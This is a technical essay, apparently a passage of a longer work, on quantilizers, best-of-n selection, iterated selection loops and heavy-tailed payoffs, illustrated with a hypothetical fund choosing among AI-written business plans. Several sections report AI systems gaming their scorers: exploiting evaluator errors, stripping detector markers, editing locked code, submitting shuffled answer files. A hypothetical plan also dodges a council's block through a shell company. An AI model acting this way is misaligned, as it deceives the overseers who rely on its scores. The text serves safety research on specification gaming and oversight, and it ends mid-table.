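A real fund can rank only a sample of the plans its proposers might write. It draws N plans, ranks them, and picks one at random from the top k, so each plan in the pool has at most a 1/k chance of being picked. If the generator writes a particular plan with probability p, the pool contains Np copies of it on average. The fund therefore returns that plan with probability at most Np/k, which means selection amplifies its probability by a factor of at most N/k.

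Picking from the top fifty of 1,000 therefore has a factor of 20, the same as an exact top-5% quantilizer, and limits expected hidden harm to $1.2 million. The factor is 100 for picking from the top ten and 1,000 for picking the single best.

Best-of-100 is the special case with N = 100 and k = 1. If the fund draws 1,000 plans and picks from the top ten, the factor is still 100, but the average score rises from 2.51 standard deviations to about 2.65. This is close to the 2.67 of an exact quantilizer because the quality of the top 1% varies less between larger pools.

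A shortlist of fixed length therefore also gives less protection as the pool grows. If a fund always picks at random from its ten best plans as a precaution, moving from 1,000 proposers to a million raises the factor (pool size divided by shortlist length) from 100 to 100,000.

### When quantilizing is the wrong choice

Taylor's guarantee limits a quantilizer's harm only relative to the generator's, so it is only as good as the generator. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Picking at random is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected any particular apple. In a heap of 10,000, picking at random from the top 1% by appearance could raise the risk from one in 10,000 to at most one in 100. The essay then raises the question of where to get a distribution this trustworthy.

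*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares three rules for choosing an output: imitation (an unfiltered draw), quantilizing, and full optimization of the score. The aim is to find which rule gives the best guarantee under different assumptions about what the score omits. Carey splits an output's true value into the score and a hidden part, which can be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the hidden part averages at least −k across the demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution.

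| What the hidden part can be | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Limited upside, unlimited downside | Quantilizing |
| Unlimited upside, limited downside | Imitation or full optimization, whichever guarantees more |
| Unlimited in both directions | Imitation |

Carey's result extends Taylor's to cases where hidden benefits are bounded. If they are at most b, the upper bound on a quantilizer's expected hidden loss rises from k/q to k/q + b(1 − q)/q. In the example where half the plans do $1 million of hidden good and half do $1 million of hidden harm, k is zero, b is $1 million and q is 0.5, so the bound is $1 million, which is exactly what the quantilizer loses.

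When the downside is limited, full optimization can guarantee more than quantilizing. Suppose no plan can do more than $5 million of hidden harm, but hidden benefits could be enormous. A few huge benefits among the plans the quantilizer excludes might then make the unfiltered plans look harmless on average, even though every plan it keeps does the full $5 million of harm. Choosing from the top 0.5% would therefore guarantee only $10 million ($15 million minus $5 million). The top plan can't do more than $5 million of harm either, so full optimization guarantees $15 million ($20 million minus $5 million). If the possible harm were $30 million, full optimization could lose $10 million, and an unfiltered draw would have the best guarantee.

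If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, any departure from imitation could be disastrous, because it makes some outputs more common and others rarer. An output that became more common might do enormous hidden harm, which in the demonstrations was balanced by the enormous benefit of an output that became rarer.

Carey also shows why a penalty for unusual outputs cannot replace a limit on amplification. Many methods maximize a weighted sum of an output's score and its similarity to demonstrations, and they usually produce a single output. Where outputs vary continuously, any single output has a base probability of zero, so the amplification and the possible loss are both infinite.

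### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizing on three simulated tasks, each with a score that a learning system could exploit.

| Task | Score given to the system | What Carey wanted | Human demonstrations | What the maximizing system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish line quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay upright and move forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
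| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball, which bounced there indefinitely |

The maximizing systems were reinforcement learners trained on the given score. For imitation, Carey trained a neural network to copy all the demonstrations, and for each quantilizer, a network to copy only the highest-scoring ones. The quantilizers' cutoffs ranged from the top half to the top 1%.

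The quantilizers beat the maximizing system at what Carey wanted in all three tasks, but they beat imitation only in Hopper, where the top-1% quantilizer did substantially better and the less selective ones gained little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These results don't match the theory very well, because Taylor's guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, where the hidden part can only lower the result. In the other two tasks, the hidden part can raise or lower the result without limit.

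Carey points out that the quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations, and that the networks copied them imperfectly. The small amount of data may also have mattered, since the top 1% of the demonstrations is only about 38 in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Imperfect copying wouldn't affect the fund, which returns a selected plan as written. So the experiments are decent evidence that maximizing a bad score is worse than selecting among human attempts, but weaker evidence about how much a filter like the fund's would improve on no filter.

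### Building a maximizer to do the job

An older objection to any limited optimizer is that it might hand its task to an unlimited one. Stuart Armstrong made this argument about satisficers, agents that stop once their expected result is good enough, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). If a satisficer creates a maximizer with the same goal, the expected result is at least as high as if it creates another satisficer. If a maximizer is easy to build, building one may be the simplest way to get a good enough result.

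In one commenter's example, Sally is a satisficer who is content with an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. She would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. If she turns herself into a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for ten, which raises her expectation to nine. Other commenters objected that Sally could get the same result without rewriting herself, by choosing her whole strategy in advance, and that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change.

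MIRI replies that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. A quantilizer is unlikely to delegate to a maximizer if delegation is rare in the base distribution, however well delegating would score. If one plan in a million is for the fund to build an unrestricted profit-maximizing agent, choosing at random from the top 1% of plans, or taking the best of 100 samples, raises the chance of selecting such a plan to at most one in 10,000.

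This works only while delegation is rare among the proposals. If 1% of the fund's proposers recommended giving the money to an autonomous trading program, and those plans had the highest forecasts, a top-1% quantilizer would choose only those plans. Taylor's theorem would still hold, because it allows a hundredfold increase, which is enough to go from 1% to 100%. Language models trained on business plans full of AI agents could easily recommend delegation this often.

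### Whether power and danger rise together

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn argues that quantilizing offers little advantage over the generator it starts from. A single draw from a model that imitates good people is about as safe as a good person, but no more capable. Lowering q makes unlikely outputs more common, which allows more capable plans but weakens the safety guarantee. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful.

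When scores follow a bell curve, stricter selection yields steadily smaller gains relative to the added draws and potential harm. Going from the top 1% to the top 0.01% raises the average score from 2.67 to 3.96 standard deviations above the mean, but it takes a hundred times as many draws and raises the worst-case limit on harm from 100 to 10,000 times the base level. Jermyn thinks the computation alone may make the method uncompetitive with using a larger model. Stricter selection would be more tempting if payoffs grew much faster than the score.

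One commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that search without a generative model, not safer than the generative models they sample from. The commenter limited this claim to cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The commenter considered an unsafe base distribution a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off, and suggested that training a new model on the filtered outputs might avoid the need for repeated sampling. Jermyn agreed with another commenter that the guarantee needs some bound on hidden harms, and doubted that anyone could find a useful one.

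The limit on harm is also only an upper bound. Stricter selection makes harmful plans more common only when they score well, as they do in the fund's figures, and the same is true of any other tendency of the proposers.

Even there, the fund can change the base level of expected harm as well as q. Its limit on expected harm is the base level divided by q, so if better training made harmful plans a tenth as common, the fund could choose from the top 0.5% of plans instead of the top 5% and keep the same $1.2 million limit.

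## What changes when winners shape the next candidates

In a single round, choosing the best of n candidates can make any output at most n times as likely. That limit depends on the proposers staying the same. But the fund could show last month's winning plan to this month's proposers, train them on the winners, or save advice based on what won. With this iterated selection, each round would start from a distribution that earlier rounds had shifted, and the limits for the separate rounds would multiply.

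### How the rounds multiply

Suppose a plan has six parts, such as its product, town and price, and the fund builds it one part at a time. At each step it draws ten options and keeps the one with the highest score, so the whole plan takes 60 draws. Each step can make an option up to ten times as likely, so a complete plan can become up to a million times as likely. If the fund instead drew 60 complete plans and kept the one with the highest score, a plan could become at most 60 times as likely.

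For example, a plan might combine six unusual choices, each of which a proposer makes one time in ten. All six appear together in about one in a million complete plans, so a pool of 60 plans contains that combination about 0.006% of the time. If the scorer instead chooses among ten draws at each step, and always ranks the unusual choice first, each step selects that choice about 65% of the time, and all six steps do so about 7.6% of the time.

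Weak proposers benefit in the same way. Suppose the best plan needs ten separate insights, and a proposer has each of them one time in ten. A pool of 1,000 complete plans will almost never contain that plan. If the fund could select for one insight at a time, with 44 draws for each, it would get all ten about 91% of the time from a total of 440 draws. But the scorer would have to recognize one insight before the others are in place, which the fund's forecaster can't do.

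In a well-known 1986 illustration, the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program to reach the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters, each a letter or a space, so there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible strings of that length. The program started with a random string, made copies with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the target, and copied that one in turn. It reached the target in a few dozen generations. But the scorer contained the answer and gave credit for every correct letter. If it had rewarded only the complete line, almost every copy would have tied at zero and the program would have done no better than blind guessing.

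Repetition also works on complete outputs if the generator learns to imitate the winners. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that taking the best of N from a best-of-N distribution is the same as taking the best of N² from the original. If one draw scores no higher than some value with probability F, the better of two does so with probability F². For a generator that imitates those winners exactly, the probability is F² for one draw and F⁴ for the better of two. After ten rounds the exponent is 2¹⁰, so a single draw is equivalent to the best of 1,024 from the original generator. In the fund's figures, that draw would be harmful about 40% of the time, up from 0.2%.

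Quantilizing also compounds over repeated rounds. After ten rounds of training to imitate the top half of its own outputs, a generator imitates the top 1/1,024 of the original's outputs. A fund that uses a gentle filter in every round can therefore end up with a very strict filter overall.

### Whether selection only sieves

Philosophers of biology have argued about whether selection creates anything. Elliott Sober held that natural selection explains why a population contains the individuals it does, but not why any individual has its traits. He compared selection to a classroom that admits only children who read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why a particular child does, which depends on that child's history.

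Karen Neander replied that cumulative selection also helps explain why a complex trait exists at all, because when selection makes one improvement common, it raises the chance that the next improvement will arise on top of it. Sober maintained that an individual's traits still come from its parents and its mutations.

In one round, a proposer writes the solvent plan before the fund's filter runs, so the filter can't be the reason the plan exists. But suppose the next proposers read the winning plan, and one of them adds a contract that stops the town from suing. The earlier selection is then a large part of the reason that contract exists. Sober could still say that the text came from a proposer and its prompt. But both philosophers can agree that selection has changed how often the proposers write such plans, and the fund's safety depends on how often they do.

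### Evolving programs

In evolutionary program search, high-scoring programs become the parents of new ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of one such system, Google's AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known results on most problems and improved on several. For example, with hints from the team about what a good arrangement would look like, it took a few days to place 112 points on a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Other researchers had failed to do this in many months of trying.

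Most of these programs were search procedures rather than answers. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and could try millions of candidates. The one-round limit would apply to the programs but not to what they find, so counting only the language model's outputs greatly understates how much selection takes place.

Georgiev and colleagues found that the most economical way to beat the published record on one simple problem was to run a weak, cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. They also found that AlphaEvolve works best when scores improve smoothly, as in Dawkins's program.

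Iteration isn't always worth the extra tokens. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reanalyzed logged runs and found that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search while generating much less text. Many loops fall far short of the limit on what compounding could achieve.

Some newer systems also make the proposers more capable. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan et al., 2026) replaced single requests to a language model with persistent agents that design and run experiments on a program between evaluations, so each proposer does more than write one short document in isolation. These agents produced better programs than an otherwise identical system without experiments, on two design tasks and with three models.

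In other systems, the filter selects the proposers themselves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent and had it modify its own code. Each new agent took a coding test, and those that still worked joined an archive of possible parents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rose with its score, fell with the number of children it had, and never reached zero. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%, although the underlying language model never changed. The system also beat a version in which the original agent made all the modifications.

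Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents outside the agents' control. Later designs have gone further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents makes the modification procedure itself editable.

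### Training the generator on winners

Another way to feed results back is to train the generator to write what the filter would have chosen. Sessa and colleagues developed BOND to get the quality of best-of-n from a single draw. At each stage, the method trains a model toward the best of a few outputs, such as two, from a reference copy, then replaces the reference copy with the newly trained model and repeats. Real training only approximates the exact doubling described above, but BOND improved Google's Gemma models on several benchmarks. Sessa and colleagues also warn that too large an n eventually leads a model to exploit errors in its reward.

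This would remove the pool of plans that the fund's staff could have inspected. The fund could still filter again. Taking the best of 1,000 plans from a generator that exactly imitates best-of-1,024 is equivalent to taking the best of about a million from the original generator.

Training *for* best-of-n is different, because the filter stays in place and the generator learns to do well under it. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) derives how strongly each output should influence such training. An output's weight is the factor by which best-of-n multiplies its probability. With n = 64, an output at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 34, one at the 90th gets 0.08, and an average one gets a weight near zero.

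Rewarding proposers only for winning encourages gambles. Suppose one style of plan has forecasts averaging $100,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, and a riskier style averages $60,000 with a standard deviation of $60,000. If both follow bell curves, the best of 1,000 steady plans is typically forecast to earn about $165,000, and the best of 1,000 risky ones about $250,000. Proposers would therefore learn the risky style, although its average plan is worse.

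Ousherovitch and Tewari tested a related objective, which counts a mathematics problem as solved if any of the model's attempts is correct. Training a small model on this objective with 64 attempts raised the share of problems it solved within 64 tries from 59.8% to 67.6%. Its success rate on a single try fell from 15.8% to 13.5%, but that drop could be due to chance. Rare answers are welcome in mathematics because wrong ones do no harm, but the fund's rare plans include the ones it was relying on its proposers not to write.

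### Saved prompts and memory

A loop can also learn without changing the model, by saving better instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on contract and code review. One language model rewrote another's instructions, a third graded the results, and the loop kept changes that didn't lower the measured pass rate.

In one case, the rewritten instructions told the model to wrap every explanation in standard phrases that the judge scored favorably. The judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no more precise at finding defects in contracts. Nothing in the loop's history had indicated that those phrases would raise the judge's scores. In another case, a data error had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The model correctly flagged the omission, the judge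 counted this as a mistake, and the loop deleted the correct tax rules from the instructions.

This is one engineer's field report, based mostly on single runs with test suites of 9 to 100 cases. It also includes a loop that seems to have worked. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the cases the loop could learn from and by 10.5 on those withheld from it.

Wahi later distinguished three kinds of adaptation. In the first, a fixed filter concentrates a fixed generator's outputs on whatever scores highest, as in the fund's original system. In the second, repeated changes to the prompt or the model adapt the generator to an unchanged scorer, as happened with the explanations. In the third, people also repair the scorer, and the generator then adapts to the repairs. Evidence that a system is safe under one kind of adaptation doesn't show that it is safe under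 the others.

Saved prompts also weaken the mathematical limit on best-of-n, because that limit is relative to what the generator writes under its current prompt. If a new prompt makes harmful plans 50 times as common and the fund then picks the best of 100, harmful plans can be chosen at most 5,000 times as often as the generator wrote them under the original prompt.

### Loops that exploited their scorers

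When winning outputs become parents of the next candidates, a scoring error that would produce one bad output in a single round can affect everything that follows. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the whole population.

AlphaEvolve exploited its scorers several times. On the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, it always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the scorer's numerical integration. On another, it had to approximate a curve with 100 points while keeping the area underneath as small as possible. The scorer joined neighboring points with straight lines, so AlphaEvolve placed the points where the lines would cut below bulges in the true curve, and it scored better than the mathematical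 optimum.

A third case was a game in which evolved programs earned 1,000 units for identifying a hidden function. For 10 units, they could send a simple question to a cheap language model that had been given the function. The programs evolved questions that got the model to reveal the function, and the best programs did so as quickly as possible. The team then restricted the model to yes-or-no answers.

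The first two exploits were easy to spot because their scores were impossible. The fund has no proven upper limit on what a business can earn, so a plan that exploited its forecaster would look like an excellent plan.

Other loops have had similar problems:

- Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reported an experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.
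- *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved programs that decide what a language model should keep in a limited working memory. The evaluator didn't check that programs stayed within the limit, and evolution exploited this. A later program, at round 1,264, exploited the same kind of gap by changing code that was supposed to be locked.
- *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trained models to do machine learning engineering. On difficult tasks, some of them took the sample answer file, shuffled it and submitted it as a solution.

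People can interrupt these loops. *Effective Harness Engineering* describes a system in which a separate agent inspects each program and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. Wahi gives fixed mechanical checks final authority, even over a favorable judge. Those checks and the tests that followed them blocked or reversed 13 changes in roughly fifty rounds. Wahi also plants test cases that no system could pass without cheating, so that a perfect score sets off an investigation. One such case, originally an accident, exposed agents that had scored 100% by reading saved answers. Without access to the answers, they scored 68.1%.

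### When proposers stop being bounded

Training the fund's proposers on winning plans weakens most of the limits that made them seem safe. If they aim for $100,000 and the fund trains them on winners forecast to earn $165,000, their average will move toward $165,000. If the training worked perfectly and the spread of forecasts stayed the same, ten rounds would raise the average to about $750,000, even though the proposers were still told to propose modest plans.

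A short horizon also limits a proposer less when winning plans shape its later proposals. A proposer that considers only the first three months can learn to recommend giving away accounting software because a ten-year forecaster scores such plans highly, without working out why they are profitable. Its proposals then serve a long-term aim, even if its reasoning still covers only three months.

Safety tests also go out of date. If the fund had established that fewer than one plan in 100,000 was harmful, ten rounds of exact training on the better of two outputs could multiply that rate by 1,024, to about one in 100. The fund would have to repeat its tests after every update, or at least every few updates.

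Restricting what proposers are able to write holds up better. If they can only fill in the form that allows 400 plans, training can change how often each plan appears but can't add another. But the loop must have no way to edit the form. Telling it not to isn't enough, as the program that changed locked code shows.

There may be no single round in which a proposer stops being bounded. The most important change comes when it learns to predict what the scorer rewards and searches for text that will win. It is then optimizing internally, so the fund can no longer treat its plans as samples generated without regard to which plan is chosen. Rewarding proposers for being chosen makes this change more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since a proposer can also improve by copying patterns from plans that happened to win.

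### Many decisions in a row

Taylor's limit on a quantilizer's expected harm covers a single choice, and Taylor warned about applying it to repeated decisions. But some sequences cause no special difficulty. If the fund picks one plan a week from the top 5%, and the harm from each plan doesn't depend on the others, the limit is $1.2 million a week, or $62.4 million a year. That is still 20 times the expected harm from unfiltered plans.

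Combinations are more dangerous. Suppose three plans in a row would buy a town's rail depot, its trucking firm and its only warehouse. Each purchase is harmless alone, but together they let the fund cut off every other business in town. If each purchase appears in 1% of plans, unfiltered choices produce all three about once in a million sequences. Choosing from the top 5% could raise the chance of each purchase to 20% and the chance of all three to 0.8%, an 8,000-fold increase.

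The fund could instead apply one quantilizer to whole years of decisions. The factor would then be 20 for the entire year, but selection would also be limited to a factor of 20 over that year, which leaves little room to improve any particular week.

A sequential version of quantilizing offers a compromise. It describes the problem as a set of states, such as "the river is clean and the business is profitable", and actions that move between them. Some states carry hidden penalties, and the designer doesn't know which. The designer does know that a reference policy σ, such as the behavior of ordinary managers, incurs an average penalty of at most η. The rule then chooses the policy π that maximizes

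average reward of π − η · max over s of Zπ(s)/Zσ(s)

where Zπ(s) and Zσ(s) are the shares of time the two policies spend in state s, with less weight on the distant future. The second term is the worst case, in which all the penalty falls on the state whose share has grown the most.

For example, suppose ordinary managers do $250,000 of hidden harm on average. One policy earns $15 million but spends 50 times as long in some state as the managers do, so it guarantees only $2.5 million. Another earns $6 million and spends at most 5 times as long in any state as the managers do, so it guarantees $4.75 million and the rule ranks it higher. The ratio is infinite for any state the managers never enter, so the rule excludes every policy that enters one.

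An efficient algorithm can find the best policy only if it has an accurate model of the states and how actions lead from one to another. The states must also record whatever makes a combination harmful, such as who owns the depot, the trucks and the warehouse. The reference policy has to stay fixed. If the fund updated it every year to match its recent behavior, each year's ratios would reset to one and the limits would multiply as before.

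### Steering and recovering

Feedback changes how the composite performs on the tests of agency, because a loop can repair its result and respond to later events. How much it can repair depends on the source of its feedback.

| Test | One round | Repeated search with a fixed scorer | Repeated funding with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers along one path over time | No | Only in how it searches | Yes |
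| Recovers after a disturbance | No | Yes, for stored candidates | Often, for the businesses too |
| Adapts when consequences change | Only if scores track them | Only if scores track them | Yes, if it learns from the results |

If someone deletes the best program from AlphaEvolve's database during a run, later rounds can rebuild something similar from its surviving relatives. The search therefore tends to recover high scores after a disturbance, much as an iterative square-root program returns to the answer after its current estimate is changed. But if the scorer is a fixed test on one computer, the search can't respond to events elsewhere.

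*Selection vs Control* notes that a good search algorithm already contains some control, because it has to decide what to evaluate next and can't recover the computing time it uses. The essay also considers whether the main difference is that only the final result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. By that standard, evolving a sorting program is mostly selection, since its failed versions use up only computing time. Running a fund that backs a business every month and learns from the results is control, because every failure costs money and changes what the fund can do next.

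Suppose the fund's latest business tries to buy the rail depot and the town council blocks the sale. The next month's prompts include this, and a few of the 1,000 new plans propose buying the depot through a shell company. If the forecaster has learned that open purchases fail, it ranks those plans highest. The fund then works around the council, although each proposer wrote only one document and the filter only sorted a list.

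The composite can persist because it carries information from month to month in its prompts, its forecaster and any retrained proposers. If the staff restored the originals of all three, the next run would be a single round again, with no record that the council had objected.

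## Choosing from the top quantile when only extreme outcomes pay

Picking at random from the top fifty of 1,000 plans would limit the fund's expected hidden harm to $1.2 million, but the pick would usually miss the runaway successes that make the fund worth running. The fund would give up little if the best plan were worth only slightly more than the next few, but few investors would accept a random pick if the best plan were worth several times the second best.

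To separate this problem from the effects of bad forecasts, we assume for now that each plan's score equals the profit it would earn, though the score still leaves out hidden harm.

### Convex payoffs and heavy tails

Stated exactly, a payoff f is convex if, for any two levels of performance x and y and any weight w between 0 and 1,

f(wx + (1 − w)y) ≤ w f(x) + (1 − w) f(y)

In words, a gamble between two levels of performance pays at least as much on average as a guaranteed average of the two. The practical result, according to Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich in *The Best Idea*, is that for most innovation problems an organization would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 merely good ones.

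An argmax filter picks the same plan whether or not payoffs are convex, because the best performer also has the highest payoff. Convexity does change how much the fund loses by picking a different plan.

Convex payoffs can also produce a heavy tail. For example, suppose each level of quality is a quarter as common as the level below it and pays twice as much. Payoffs then roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a payoff above x is

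P(X > x) = x^(−α)

with the smallest possible payoff set to 1. The tail index α is 2 here, because doubling the payoff makes it 2² = 4 times as rare. If each level were half as common as the one below, α would be 1. Every level would then add the same amount to the average, and the average would have no limit. For α above 1, the average payoff is α/(α − 1).

### Fields where a few outcomes dominate

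Venture capital is the best-documented case. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) studied 1,808 early-stage investments on AngelList, a platform for investing in startups. The top 1% of profitable investments returned at least 22 times the amount invested. A Pareto curve with a tail index of about 1.3 fitted the profitable returns. (Othman reports 2.3, the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher.) A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted the smaller returns well but gave the best return, more than 100 times the investment, a probability of almost zero.

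*Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) draws on several larger datasets and suggests a tail index of 1.05. It warns that the Pareto curve allows unlimited returns, whereas the best investments of the past two decades returned between 50 and 1,000 times the money invested.

A third estimate is much less extreme. De Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, looked at the amounts raised when 2,037 venture-backed companies first sold shares to the public, and their results imply a tail index of about 2.5. That data covers only companies successful enough to go public, and it measures the money raised instead of the investors' returns. The difference between the estimates matters a great deal. If each fitted curve held all the way up, the top 1% of outcomes would account for these shares of the total value:

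| Data | Tail index α | Share of value in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts raised in first share sales | 2.5 | 6% |
| Profitable AngelList investments | 1.3 | 35% |
| Early-stage venture returns | 1.05 | 80% |

Payoffs in drug discovery are also skewed, though less so. *Quantifying Market Trajectories* reports peak annual US sales for 391 drugs. The median was $462 million, the average was $1.13 billion and the highest was $15.1 billion. On a logarithmic scale the figures roughly form a bell curve, so a lognormal distribution describes them better than a Pareto one. The sample includes only drugs that reached the market. According to *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, the 4% of projects that succeed have to pay for the 96% that fail.

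The effects of even small changes to a finished product can have a heavy tail. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a few outlying ideas accounted for a large share of the gains. It models the effects with a distribution that has a tail index of 1.31.

### How many candidates to draw

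A designer has reason to draw far more candidates when payoffs are heavy-tailed. If payoffs follow a bell curve, doubling a pool from 1,000 to 2,000 candidates raises the best one's expected payoff, measured from the average, by about 6%. If they follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, doubling the pool multiplies the best one's expected payoff by 2^(1/α), an increase of 32% for α = 2.5 and 70% for α = 1.3.

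De Treville and colleagues applied this to a European venture capital firm that received 3,631 proposals over 11 years, evaluated about 700 of them and invested in 35. The firm turned away another 66 interesting proposals because its staff had no time to evaluate them. With a tail index of 2.5, evaluating those 66 would have raised the expected value of the best 35 by about 3.7%. For an average US fund of $151 million, that is more than $5 million, and the extra staff time would have cost less than $500,000. In one simulation, only three of the 35 investments changed, but one of the new ones was worth more than twice the investment it replaced.

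Ely Dahan and Haim Mendelson had earlier worked out how many product concepts a company should test if it will develop only the best one. They used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many draws. Let c be the cost of a test and b the scale of the profits. For a thin tail, the best number of tests is b/c. For a tail index α above 1, it is

n = [ (b / cα) · Γ(1 − 1/α) ]^(α/(α − 1))

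where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If b is 100 times c, a company with a thin tail should run 100 tests. With α = 2 it should run about 7,900, and with α = 1.5 about 5.7 million.

If the cost of a test falls by half, the company with the thin tail doubles its number of tests and spends the same total, while the company with α = 2 quadruples its number of tests and doubles its spending. So as language models make proposals cheaper, a fund with heavy-tailed payoffs should want its pool to grow faster than the price falls. Under an argmax filter, the amplification factor grows as fast as the pool.

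### What a random pick from the top ten gives up

Suppose the fund draws 1,000 plans and picks at random from the ten best instead of taking the best one. This cuts the amplification factor from 1,000 to 100, whatever the distribution of payoffs. The payoff given up varies enormously between distributions. The table gives payoffs in standard deviations above the average for the bell curve, in multiples of the average for the exponential distribution, and in multiples of the smallest payoff for the Pareto distributions.

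| Distribution of payoffs | Expected value of the best plan | Expected value of a random pick from the top ten | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 3.24 | 2.65 | 82% |
| Exponential | 7.49 | 5.56 | 74% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 56 | 20 | 35% |
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | 1,760 | 277 | 16% |

For a Pareto distribution, the second-best plan is worth on average 1 − 1/α times as much as the best. That is half as much when α = 2 and a sixth as much when α = 1.2, so a pick that misses the best plan usually misses most of the value. The fund would keep about 19% with Othman's tail index of 1.3, and about 45% with a lognormal distribution that has the median and average of the drug sales.

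These are averages over many pools, and with a heavy tail they depend on a few exceptional pools. When α = 1.2, the best plan is worth 1,760 on average, but less than about 430 in half of all pools. A fund that chooses only once has less reason to care about the average.

The random pick does reduce the worst-case harm per dollar earned, because the limit on harm falls tenfold in every row while the expected payoff falls by less. The improvement shrinks as the tail gets heavier, from a factor of about eight for the bell curve to about 1.6 for α = 1.2.

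### Hits and misses

Some projects have an even simpler payoff. A proof is either complete or worthless, and a drug either wins approval or doesn't. Call each success a hit, and suppose all hits have the same value. Each output from the generator is a hit with probability s and harmful with probability p. It can be both, as when a profitable process poisons a river.

An accurate scorer ranks every hit above every miss, so the quantilizer's top fraction q contains all the hits if q is at least s. The chance of picking a hit is then s/q, and the chance of picking a harmful output is at most p/q. The worst case is therefore p/s harmful outputs per hit, regardless of q. Raising q lowers the chance of a hit and the upper bound on the chance of harm in the same proportion.

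If q is smaller than s, every pick is a hit. Lowering q further can't improve on that, but it keeps raising the upper bound on harm, since the harmful outputs might be among the highest scorers. The table shows both effects when one output in 10,000 is a hit.

| Top fraction q | Chance of a hit | Highest possible chance of harm, if 1 output in 1,000,000 is harmful | Highest possible chance of harm, if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
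|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When harmful outputs are a hundred times rarer than hits, the best choice is q = 1 in 10,000, which gives the fund a hit every time with at most a 1% chance of harm. When harmful outputs are as common as hits, every hit might be harmful, and no value of q rules that out.

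The fund's figures are close to the bad case. If a hit is any plan forecast to earn over $10 million, 0.5% of plans are hits and 0.2% are harmful, so p/s is 40%. This matches the share of harmful plans among the winners in a pool of 1,000. A pick from the top 5% is a hit 10% of the time and harmful 4% of the time, which is also a ratio of 40%.

A random pick is much more useful when the pool contains plenty of hits. Suppose again that one plan in 10,000 is a hit and one in a million is harmful, and that the fund can draw 100,000 plans. Taking the best plan almost always gives a hit, but the chance of harm could be as high as 10%. Picking at random from the top ten gives a hit 87% of the time and limits the chance of harm to 1%. Taking the best of only 10,000 plans has the same 1% limit but gives a hit just 63% of the time. So if hits are equally valuable and computation is cheap, picking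 at random from the top of a large pool is better than taking the best of a small one.

### How strict the best quantile becomes

With a Pareto distribution there is no ceiling on payoffs, so choosing more strictly always raises the expected payoff. But it also raises k/q, Taylor's limit on expected harm, so a designer who wants the best guaranteed result chooses q to maximize

(α/(α − 1)) · q^(−1/α) − k/q

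The first term is the average payoff in the top fraction q, and the second is the limit on harm. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q* = (k(α − 1))^(α/(α − 1))

The exponent is the same as in Dahan and Mendelson's formula because the problems have the same structure. Each increase in the amplification factor adds to the possible harm, just as each extra test in their problem costs money.

If hidden harm averages one hundredth of the smallest payoff, so that k = 0.01, the best choices are as follows.

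| Tail index α | Best q | Expected payoff | Limit on expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
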